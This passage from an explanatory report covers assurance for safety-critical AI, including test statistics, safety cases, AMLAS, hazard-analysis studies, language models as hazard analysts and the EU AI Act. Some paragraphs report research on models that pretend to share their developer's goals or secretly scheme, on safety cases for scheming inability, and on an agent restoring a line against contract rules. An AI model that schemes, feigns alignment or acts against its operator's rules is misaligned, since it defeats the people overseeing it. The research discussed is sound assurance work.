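The conditions also need numerical limits, so that people can tell which trials count. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) starts from the requirement that a self-parking car must not hit a pedestrian unless the car is standing still. It traces the hazard to conditions such as fog, rain and poor light, and defines each in physical units. Heavy rain begins at 0.77 cm an hour, and the densest class of fog means visibility below 60 metres. The head-CT developer could do the same by replacing "older bleed" with "bleed 10 to 21 days after the injury".

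### What a test without failures shows

Suppose the developer retrains the head-CT tool and runs the new version, 4.0, on 1,000 scans with confirmed bleeds. It misses none. The true miss rate could still be above zero, because a tool that misses one bleed in 5,000 would usually pass the same test.

A short calculation gives the largest plausible miss rate. If the tool misses a proportion p of bleeds, and each scan is an independent trial, the chance of no misses in n scans is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

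(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 bleeds, the limit is 0.3%. Suppose only 40 of them were about two weeks old, the kind that earlier versions often missed. Even though the tool caught all 40, the limit for that group is 3/40, or 7.5% (7.2% by the exact formula). A single miss among the 40 would raise both this limit and the one for all 1,000.

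| Bleeds in the test | Missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of all kinds | 0 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 of all kinds | 1 | 0.5% |
| 40 older bleeds | 0 | 7% |
| 40 older bleeds | 1 | 11% |

A radiologist who reads "no misses in 1,000 bleeds" in the manual could reasonably stop worrying about unflagged scans. The manual should add that the test contained only 40 older bleeds and that the tool might miss up to 7% of them. Lowering that limit to 0.3% would take a test on 1,000 older bleeds with no misses. At the 4% share in this test set, the developer would have to collect 25,000 bleeds to get that many, or 50 years' worth from a hospital that sees 500 a year.

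*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) addresses this problem by dividing the operating domain into situations, such as heavy rain for a camera system, and estimating the risk and its uncertainty separately for each. It then weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs to get an overall risk. The division shows where evidence is thin, but it also leaves less data for each estimate. Three yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, wind and darkness, make eight situations. If a developer spreads 1,000 failure-free trials evenly over them, the upper limit on the failure rate in each is 2.4%.

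The 3/n formula also depends on how the developer chose the trials. They must be independent, and five scans of the same patient are not. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) add in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the test cases have to be statistically representative of real use, and that a result from one environment doesn't carry over to another.

Repairs also make a safety property harder to show, because they can introduce new faults. If version 4.0 had missed a bleed and the developer had retrained it, the count would start again from zero. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure. The head-CT developer would need fresh scans for this, since a model can do well on the scans it was trained on without learning anything that helps with others.

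A test can also miss failures that it doesn't check for. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) examined 456 recorded runs of an AI agent handling telecoms customers in a benchmark. In one run, the agent read that the contract for a phone line had ended but restored the line anyway. The run scored as a success because the benchmark checks only the outcome. The benchmark's scoring flagged 231 runs. Huang added a check against the company's rules, a rough check on whether the agent's information supported its actions, and a monitor trained to spot failing runs early. Together, these raised the number of flagged runs to 407.

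Huang does not treat the other 49 runs as evidence that the agent complied. The method records each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. The head-CT test could miss failures in a similar way. If the "confirmed" bleeds are those a radiologist noticed at the time, the test set leaves out any bleed that both the radiologist and the tool would miss.

### Failures too rare to test for

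A limit of 0.3% may be good enough for the head-CT tool, since the 45-minute timer catches some of what the model misses. Other systems need far lower rates. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini note, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. But by the 3/n formula, showing that a system meets this requirement would take three billion hours without a failure.

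In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single test unit would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 units running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years, and one failure would still give a very uncertain estimate of the failure rate.

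In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some belief and updates it as evidence arrives. If the observer starts with no opinion and the software runs for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it survives a further time t is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a thousand hours without failure justify even odds that the next thousand will also be free of failure. For even odds on a billion hours, the observer has to watch a billion hours without failure or have strong reasons for confidence before the test begins.

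Those reasons are hard to find. Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A good track record doesn't help much either. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the expected chance of failure is still about 8%.

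Developers can also have a second team write a separate program as a check on the first. In experiments, this improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the two programs had failed independently, because some inputs were difficult for both. A second bleed detector would probably struggle with the same two-week-old bleeds.

Butler and Finelli allow for an exception when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run them quickly. If an input arrives once a month in real use and takes a tenth of a second to test, the million years of testing drop to 16 days. The head-CT tool is a little like this, since a computer can analyse archived scans much faster than a hospital produces them. But testers also need a confirmed diagnosis for every scan to know the right answer, and analysing scans faster doesn't make those diagnoses available any sooner.

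Driverless cars bring the problem out of the laboratory. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse. The answer is the 3/n formula turned round:

n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take even longer, because the fleet would have to be involved in about 96 deaths first. If its death rate matched that of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

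A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that rate, they would reach 275 million miles in just over five months.

The objection is fair, but a fleet of that size is mostly in customers' hands, so the evidence arrives after release and other road users bear the risk while the miles accumulate. If the software is updated during those months, some of the miles are also driven by a different system. Testing before release is realistic for more common harms. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate of reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough.

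*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate the very highest levels of reliability. A developer that needs those levels has to combine test results with other kinds of evidence and explain why the combination is convincing.

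### Testing the instructions on users

None of the tests so far has involved a radiologist. Before release, the developer can also run a usability test, in which people similar to the future users work through the tasks where a mistake could hurt someone. They use the finished product and the real manual, with only as much training as real users will get. The testers watch without helping, record every error and near miss, and then ask the participants to explain what they did.

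In one task, a radiologist might get a list of 30 scans that includes an unflagged scan of a 78-year-old who fell two weeks ago. The manual says to read such scans within the hour. If the radiologist leaves this scan until last and explains that they took the missing flag to mean there was no bleed, the developer learns that the manual or the display is misleading and can still change them.

The number of participants determines which errors the test is likely to reveal. If an error affects a proportion q of users, the chance of seeing it at least once among n participants is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For 15 participants and an error that affects one user in ten:

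1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79

The test therefore has a 79% chance of revealing the error, but the chance would be 14% for an error that affects one user in 100. If none of the 15 test users makes a particular mistake, the formula from the scan test still allows for up to 18% of all users making it.

Small groups within the 15 participants present the same problem as the 40 older bleeds. If only five of the participants are locums, the test has a 41% chance of revealing a mistake that one locum in ten would make. Usability tests are good at finding common problems while the developer can still fix them, but they can't show that serious mistakes will be rare. They also make the manual look more effective than it will be in practice, because the participants have just had the chance to read it.

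### Safety cases and the AMLAS method

The head-CT developer now has a test of the model, a usability test, some checks on the timer and an assumption about hospital staffing. A safety case joins them into one argument that the tool is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to fields including cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

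A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, evidence is data that bears on it, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Developers can easily leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for attaching evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. For the head-CT tool, a test in which it missed none of 1,000 bleeds is evidence about a particular hospital only if that hospital's patients resemble those in the test, and the safety case must include an argument that they do.

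A small safety case for the tool could look like this:

```
CLAIM: Radiologists read scans with bleeds within an hour,
       apart from a small, stated share
ARGUMENT: A flag or the timer brings the scan to the top of the
          list, and a radiologist then opens it
├─ CLAIM: Version 4.0 misses at most 0.3% of bleeds
│  ├─ ARGUMENT: The test scans resemble the hospital's scans
│  └─ EVIDENCE: No misses in 1,000 confirmed bleeds
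├─ CLAIM: An unread scan reaches the top after 45 minutes
│  ├─ ARGUMENT: The timer has its own server, so it keeps
│  │            running if the detector crashes
│  └─ EVIDENCE: Timer tests with the detector switched off
└─ CLAIM: A radiologist opens the top scan within 15 minutes
   ├─ ARGUMENT: Radiologists work down the list from the top
   ├─ EVIDENCE: Usability test with 15 radiologists
   └─ ASSUMPTION: A radiologist is always on duty
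```

A critic can attack specific points in a case laid out like this. The flag and the timer both depend on the last branch, so the whole argument fails if no radiologist is on duty. The developer has to state in the instructions for use that the argument assumes one is. The timer branch also has a gap. If three newly flagged scans arrive just after the timer has moved an old one to the top, they may push it down again. Safety engineers call this kind of doubt a defeater, and the developer has to answer it or record it as a residual risk.

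AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the branch of the safety argument that covers the model. Each of its six stages produces evidence and part of the argument. It was originally meant for models that learn from labelled examples, such as the bleed detector, but Imrie and colleagues adapted it to systems that learn by trial and error.

| Stage | Main product | For the head-CT tool |
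|---|---|---|
| Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | The detector must flag bleeds in adults on two scanner models |
| Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form that engineers can test | It misses at most 0.3% of bleeds |
| Data management | Requirements for the data, with reasons, and the datasets | Scans from both scanners, including enough older bleeds |
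| Model learning | The model, a development log and internal test results | Version 4.0 and a record of the choices behind it |
| Model verification | Test results and a log of how the testers got them | The test on 1,000 bleeds that played no part in training |
| Model deployment | Tests inside the whole system and a log of erroneous behaviour | A trial in a working hospital queue |

At the data stage, developers check whether the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. To make the labels for a skin-cancer detector accurate, Imrie and colleagues suggest that at least three experts check each image and label it cancerous if they are in doubt. Developers can return to an earlier stage if a later one reveals a problem. For example, if the model fails verification on older bleeds, they may have to collect more examples of them and train it again.

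AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements of the wider system are correct; their justification belongs in the overall safety case. A team could therefore complete all six stages without noticing a hazard that the analysis had missed.

### Objections to safety cases

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find reasons to believe it, especially when the company has already announced a release date. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision. They also discuss Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that developers preparing a proper safety case collect evidence from the start of development, and that Greenblatt's complaint applies to cases written at the end.

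This defends the ideal better than the practice, since a team can select convenient evidence over years as easily as over a week. Outside critics offer better protection. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach they take from Leveson. The six reviewers first noted their doubts separately to avoid influencing each other. One round of review took about four person-months, which is a lot to ask of a company that releases models every few months.

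Assumptions that nobody has written down are harder to attack. An argument may be coherent only because its writers drew the system's boundary in a convenient place or left out an awkward fact. Barrett, Bloomfield and four colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest searching for such omissions directly. They adapt HAZOP's guide words, applying terms such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed" to every claim and piece of evidence. A critic who applied "assumed" to the head-CT case would soon ask who makes sure that a radiologist is on duty.

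Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance warn that a safety argument from the design stage can quickly go out of date as conditions change. They propose software that measures fog, light and other conditions while the car is running and recalculates how much confidence to place in the object detector.

Another remedy is to give the safety case an expiry date and a list of changes that suspend it. Barrett, Bloomfield and four colleagues illustrate this with RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. Its safety case lasts three months and covers only the model version, supporting software and permissions it specifies. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code but can't add it to the product until the company has repeated its tests. Suspending the agent doesn't affect code in robots that customers already own, so the company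 also needs a plan for audits and recalls.

The head-CT developer controls less than RobotCorp does. A hospital can replace a scanner or cut the night shift without telling the developer. The developer can list in the instructions the changes that would invalidate its evidence, but it relies on hospital staff to recognise them.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), both include safety cases in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues welcome this interest but object that the research behind it uses the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. Most of the published work uses tests for dangerous abilities to judge whether a finished model is safe to release. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its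 development, and that its not crashing in testing is only part of the evidence.

Their example starts from the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under that claim, the argument addresses two hazardous events, a model that only pretends to share its developer's goals and a model that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, it covers measures during development, at release and afterwards. A developer might look at what the training data teach about weapons, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and then add filters for the requests that still get through.

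Some risk will still remain, and Feakins and colleagues want a named "risk owner" to decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. They mention work by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Additional training cut the measured rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and the developer might accept the rest as residual risk.

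To judge whether that is reasonable, the risk owner would need to know how closely the test tasks resemble real use, the condition Littlewood and Strigini set in 1993. The owner would also need to know how many tasks the model will perform, because 1% of a million tasks is 10,000. The example from Feakins and colleagues doesn't settle these questions, since it is an illustration based on published research, not a safety case for a particular model. They also expect many quantitative methods to have difficulty with systems this uncertain.

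In an external engineering review, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined the published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Google DeepMind had argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming when the company used it internally. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit, then compared it with what they would expect in an established safety-critical industry.

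They couldn't tell exactly which system the case covered. The paper described the models and tests but did not specify whether the claim applied to the model alone or also to its tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. A head-CT safety case with the same gap would not specify whether it covered only the detector or the whole queue, or whether one hospital or a thousand would use it.

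The case also set no numerical target for risk and did not define severe harm. The reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses of more than a billion dollars, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Without a target, nobody can say how much testing is enough. The head-CT developer knows it needs about 1,000 bleeds only because it has chosen a limit of 0.3%.

Google DeepMind listed several doubts about its own safety argument but still expected it to hold in the near future. The reviewers inferred that the company considered the remaining risks acceptable, but the paper did not estimate those risks or explain why they were acceptable. The people supervising the model therefore had no published statement of what they should still watch for.

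These gaps are in a published document, and Google DeepMind may have had further analyses that it didn't release. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research. They also say the gaps reflect the state of the field, not a failing specific to one company.

Even a complete safety case doesn't help much if the person who approves the system hasn't understood it. This is more likely now that AI can produce long, coherent documents that nobody has thought through. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and four colleagues proposed that decision-makers should have to demonstrate their understanding. In one test, a manager explains the system to a colleague without notes and then answers questions for 15 minutes. In another, an expert plants errors in an analysis and the manager has to find them. Managers would also list what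 they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it.

In one of the RobotCorp tests, the manager has to write a single page explaining the system and its risks to a production-line operator with no background in safety assurance. For the head-CT tool, the equivalent would be a page for a locum doctor on a first night shift. A manager who can't explain on that page which bleeds the tool might miss, and what to do about them, probably isn't ready to approve its release.

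The team has not yet tried these tests on real decision-makers. The one-page test also assesses the writer, and an expert could approve a page that an operator misreads, so the developer would still have to give the page to some operators and watch what they do.

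## How well hazard analysis finds the hazards: experiments, comparisons with incidents, and interviews

A safety case can address only the hazards that someone has found. No real system has a complete list of hazards to check an analysis against, so researchers have compared analysts' findings with each other or with incident records.

### Three methods on the same three systems

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested FTA, FMEA and STPA with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it. At the end of each session, the group agreed on one list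 of software safety requirements.

The main measure was recall:

recall = requirements reported with one method / requirements reported with all three methods

Coverage is the same fraction for types of requirement, such as those dealing with missing input or wrong output.

| Method | Mean recall | Mean coverage | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | 0.23 | 0.40 | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 0.63 | 94 minutes |
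| STPA | 0.44 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |

STPA took about a third longer than FTA, but its recall was nearly twice as high, so it also found the most per minute. The groups using STPA took almost all of their two hours and might have found more with extra time.

The recall figures are probably best read as each method's share of the combined output, because the unrounded means (0.231, 0.326 and 0.443) add up to exactly 1. That would happen if the total counted a requirement again each time another method found it. The only other explanation is that no two methods ever led to the same requirement, which is hard to believe. If repeats were counted, three methods that all produced the same ten requirements would each score 0.33, although each had found every known requirement. A recall of 0.44 therefore may not mean that the students found 44% of the known requirements. Nor does it mean that they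 found 44% of all the requirements there were to find, because the total leaves out any that every group missed.

Statisticians can estimate what everybody missed, using a technique developed for counting wild animals. Suppose two teams analyse the head-CT tool separately. One finds 30 hazards, the other finds 20, and ten are on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's hazards. If it also found a third of all hazards, the total is:

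30 × 20 / 10 = 60

The teams listed 40 hazards between them, so about 20 are missing. This estimate assumes that a hazard one team finds is no easier than average for the other team to find. In practice, both teams will think of a server crash, and both may overlook the two-week-old bleeds. The lists then overlap more than the estimate assumes, so it puts the number of missing hazards too low.

The Stuttgart results come from nine lists, three for each method, written by students with little experience of safety analysis. Counting requirements doesn't show which ones matter. Still, the experiment is a fairer test of STPA than the workshop presentations its inventors cite, even though a member of Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's research group was developing software for the method. It supports the inventors' claim that STPA finds more, but not their claim that it takes fewer resources, at least for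 beginners.

Evidence on the completeness of HAZOP is scarcer. The mammography robot study suggests only that guide words can miss requirements that STPA would find.

### Two hospital teams and their incident reports

In 2009 two teams of hospital staff from the same English NHS trust carried out separate FMEAs of how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that require blood-level checks. The teams broke the process into similar steps but listed different failures and gave them very different scores, so what the trust would have fixed first depended on which team did the analysis. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government health agency, summarises the result as a failure to reach similar conclusions about either the failures or their severity.

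Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then checked the two analyses against other evidence. One of the researchers followed pharmacists round the wards for two weeks and saw the same main steps that the teams had drawn. But the teams' lists of failures covered only 13 of the 22 relevant incidents in the trust's database from the previous three years. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.

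Omitted doses were the most common incident in the database, but neither team had thought of them. HAZOP's guide words start with omission and STPA's table starts with "not provided", so either method would probably have prompted someone to ask what happens if the patient never gets the drug. The teams could also have checked the database, which already contained the incidents when they met. Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams need sources of information beyond their own experience.

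The 59% hit rate is based on only 22 incidents, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 77%. All nine misses come from just two gaps in the lists. The database also contains only what staff chose to report. The teams expected most of their failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams tended to imagine the worst effects when they scored severity. But the database's frequency estimates could be wrong just as easily as the teams' estimates.

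They also sent the results to 56 colleagues who had declined to join the teams. Only three replied, but one, a senior doctor, pointed out that the lists left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's age and weight. A developer can check a list with little effort by sending it to a few people who do the job, provided that they answer.

### What goes wrong when teams multiply the scores

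A team that has found a hazard can still put it too far down the list. FMEA ranks failures by multiplying three scores, and Shebl and colleagues argue that this arithmetic is invalid. The scores are ordinal, meaning that they put failures in order but don't measure the distance between them. Their example starts with two failures that tie:

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | With one more point of severity |
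|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | 9 × 3 × 8 = 216 |

An extra point of severity adds 64 to one product and 24 to the other. Extra severity does matter more when a failure is common, so this difference would be reasonable if the scores were real quantities, but they are labels for unevenly spaced categories. On the hospital teams' scale, an occurrence score of 5 meant one failure every six months, and a 9 meant one every three or four days. A 1.8-fold increase in the score therefore represented a roughly 50-fold increase in frequency.

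Ties are common too. Three ten-point scales allow 1,000 combinations but only 120 different products, and 24 of the combinations give 72. In the FMEA table for the head-CT tool, the false alarm scored 56 and the scan that never reaches the tool scored 54. A team working down that list would deal with the false alarm first, even though it causes a delay of a few minutes while the missing scan leaves a bleed unflagged. Scoring the false alarm's severity as 3 instead of 4 would have reversed the order.

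A developer that has measured a rate, such as the share of bleeds the model misses, can use that rate directly. If it has only categories, the military grid is safer because it assigns a risk level to each pair of severity and probability without multiplying them.

### Language models as hazard analysts

Adding analysts is expensive, whereas a language model can draft a table in minutes. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave the same piping diagram to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini. With Llama, a worksheet cost about one US cent. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to a worksheet that experts had prepared, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid, so a worksheet can closely resemble an expert's even when most of its scenarios are invalid. Most of the safeguards the models proposed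 were procedures, which rank near the bottom of the order of risk reduction.

Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA unaided and found both analyses weak. The models' later answers failed to build on their earlier ones, a serious fault because each step of STPA depends on the last. *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2025) had product-safety professionals rate ChatGPT's work on six consumer products. ChatGPT was generally better at brainstorming possible failures and remedies than at giving advice, which the professionals found too generic and "occasionally outlandish".

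Far stronger models than GPT-4o now exist, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a developer could get today. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that stronger models do better. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, they built a tool that does STPA with language models and had it analyse itself. They had written 29 principles for such a tool, such as logging every call to a model and never inventing a safety standard. The tool's analysis covered 26 of the 29 when it used Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 15 when it used a weaker pair of models.

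Their software also addresses one cause of gaps by creating four blanks for every control action, one for each way the action could be unsafe. The model has to fill each blank or explain why it doesn't apply. This can't help if a controller is missing from the diagram. The scoring was also fairly generous because it searched the text for key phrases, so an analysis could get credit for mentioning a topic without getting it right.

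The most useful test for a developer used language models to extend an existing list of possible failures. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, studied the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web tool that plans radiotherapy automatically. Experts had already found 290 possible failures. Staff who knew the tool well then questioned ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, phi4-reasoning and OpenAI's oss-120B, and collected 190 suggestions. After they removed duplicates and vague or irrelevant suggestions, 79 new failures remained.

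Only three of the 79 passed the team's threshold for high risk, and all three involved missed checks. In one, users skip a quality check because they assume the software has done it. In another, they assume a colleague has done it. In the third, nobody has the job of checking the outlines of organs and tumours that the software draws. The earlier analysis already included missed checks, but gave the cause as too much trust in the software. In the new entries, the cause is unclear roles. Training can address misplaced trust, but a hospital with unclear roles has to name someone to do the check. Two groups of users in South Africa said their own procedures made these failures unlikely, but agreed that people could become complacent if they believed the software had checked everything.

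The models were much worse at scoring. Their average risk product was 110, compared with 36 for the experts, mostly because they rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. The study also had no comparison group. A fresh group of people might have added many entries to the radiotherapy list too, since two hospital teams found different failures in the same antibiotic process.

Models can also draw on records of past incidents, the source that the antibiotic teams neglected. In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) generate scenarios in the format of NASA's database of aviation incident reports and link each one to the most similar real reports, so that an analyst can check it. Including a few examples in the prompt raised the share of valid outputs, meaning those with the right format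 and the requested outcome, by about 52%. The researchers judged realism by resemblance to real reports, which favours scenarios close to past incidents, and a new kind of product has few reports to draw on.

Even a good draft could do harm if it stops people looking further. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models this mathematically. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which an engineer working alone would find 85 and a language model 65. If the engineer starts from the model's list, four things reduce the chance of finding each of the 35 it missed. The list narrows what the engineer considers (a factor of 0.8), checking it takes up most of the effort (0.3), the engineer drops some findings that the model didn't share (0.7), and managers cut the time available (0.6):

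0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.09

The engineer finds about three of the 35, for a total of 68, well short of the 85 they would have found alone. If the engineer makes a list first and then asks the model for gaps, the total is about 90. In the first arrangement, the model would have to find about 84 hazards by itself before its help stopped making things worse. (Siddique gives the figure as 74, but the paper's own formula yields 84.)

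Siddique chose these factors as plausible illustrations and did not measure them. The factor of 0.3 accounts for most of the predicted loss, and it assumes that an engineer with 30% of the time finds 30% as much, although engineers usually find the obvious hazards first. A simple experiment could test the prediction by giving half of a group of engineers the model's draft at the start and the other half the same draft after they had written their own lists. Until someone runs that experiment, the developer of the head-CT tool loses little by having its team write a list before anyone opens the model's draft.

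### What developers did instead

Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people who worked on or taught complex systems. All eight thought it important to consider hazards, but only one described a formal process that the company tracked. The researchers had approached 37 people, mostly through personal connections, and two of the eight who took part asked to see the questions in advance. The researchers suspect that people were wary of discussing risks they might be liable for. A later presentation by Martelaro and colleagues reports the same themes from 11 interviews.

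For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners whose work included the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The practitioners usually began by reading about similar technologies and brainstorming about who could be harmed, sometimes with a set of structured questions. Engineers tested the models, for instance by comparing results between groups of people or trying to provoke bad outputs. Managers reviewed how product teams had made their decisions. Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but some organisations let teams choose whether to take part. After release, the practitioners had no rigorous way to find harms unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them.

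These activities overlap with hazard analysis, and a good brainstorm might well find the two-week-old bleeds. But the activities include no procedure that takes a team through every part or every control action, so nobody can tell afterwards which questions the team never asked. One research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that it was hard to get people to write down a model of the whole system, which a team needs before it can start STPA.

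The obstacles were mostly organisational. Companies judged product teams by their launches, and a risk review could delay a launch. People who found a problem often had no authority to get it fixed. One interviewee had about a month to build a set of test cases designed to make a model fail. Martelaro and colleagues heard that some organisations were reluctant to look for hazards because they feared being held responsible. Teams kept their records in spreadsheets, and one company knew of specialised software but wouldn't pay for it. Another paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later occurred, which gave them no reason to want it prevented.

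Teams also left out people who could have helped with the analysis. One team excluded its designer "because he doesn't have AI in his title", although he may have known the most about what users would misunderstand. Another interviewee said that users might overestimate a system that was safe within its limits, and Martelaro and colleagues report that interviewees wanted better ways to teach users those limits. Teaching them is harder for a team that doesn't study its users.

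Rismani and colleagues also introduced their 30 practitioners to FMEA and STPA, with about five minutes of explanation and ten of discussion for each. The practitioners liked the structure of both methods but doubted that either would work for a model with no defined use. A product manager said the methods were very far from the company's engineering culture, and several practitioners wanted evidence that STPA worked before investing in it. These are first impressions from 2022, mostly from people at large technology companies, and practice may have changed. But Mylius found that in 2025 the safety policies of the leading AI companies still described no systematic method for finding hazards.

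Mylius recommends that companies publish the method they use and, if they have none, try STPA on a single threat. One or two people could do this after a few weeks of study and compare the results with the risks the company already knew about. Publishing those comparisons would provide some of the evidence that the practitioners asked for. Hong and colleagues expect language models to reduce the work enough for hazard analysis to become routine, but that would not help where a manager prefers not to know about the hazards.

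Lack of time can prevent even a short analysis. Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, introduced FMEA to a children's department in a Finnish hospital. Staff proposed 19 topics and completed analyses of eight, each of which took two to four hours of meetings. They dropped seven of the others because the participants had no time.

### Whether an incomplete list is still worth making

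The eight Finnish teams found 59 possible failures and planned 52 corrective actions. Färlin-Helin and colleagues consider the method suitable for the department because it got people from different professions to go through a process together and agree on what to change. They did not check the teams' lists against incidents, and they acknowledge that studies of FMEA seldom report whether failures became less common afterwards.

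Shebl and colleagues criticise FMEA but similarly defend it as useful for helping a mixed group map and understand a process. Their own results support this. The two antibiotic teams disagreed about failures and scores, but they drew similar maps, and the maps matched what happened on the wards. An engineer working on the head-CT tool might learn while drawing such a map that one doctor covers several hospitals at night. That could change the design even if the resulting table is incomplete.

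Shared understanding is a good reason to hold the meeting, but it doesn't make the list more complete or support a developer's claim to have identified all the hazards. None of these studies measured whether teams with a better shared understanding built safer products. The benefit also depends on people taking part, so a company that has a language model write the table and one engineer approve it may get a longer list but lose most of the understanding. Only the people at the meeting benefit, and a locum who joins the night rota a year later knows only what the developer wrote down and the hospital passed on.

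## What the law requires developers to tell deployers and operators

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules for what a developer must tell a deployer and how the deployer must prepare its staff. The strictest rules cover systems the Act classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applications. Others are high-risk because they are, or are part of, products that already need an outside safety check under EU law. Those products include much medical software, so the head-CT tool would be high-risk too. Most of these rules have not taken effect yet.

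### Article 9: which risks the developer must manage

*Article 9*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, contains the rules on risk management. The developer must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and update the analysis with data collected after release. It must also test the system against thresholds it has set in advance. The head-CT developer, for example, couldn't test its tool on the 1,000 bleeds first and then choose a limit of 0.3% because the tool had met it.

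The measures against these risks follow the usual order of design, safeguards and information, with training where appropriate. The developer must reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", with no exception for cost. On paper, this makes the design step stricter than in the American military's order.
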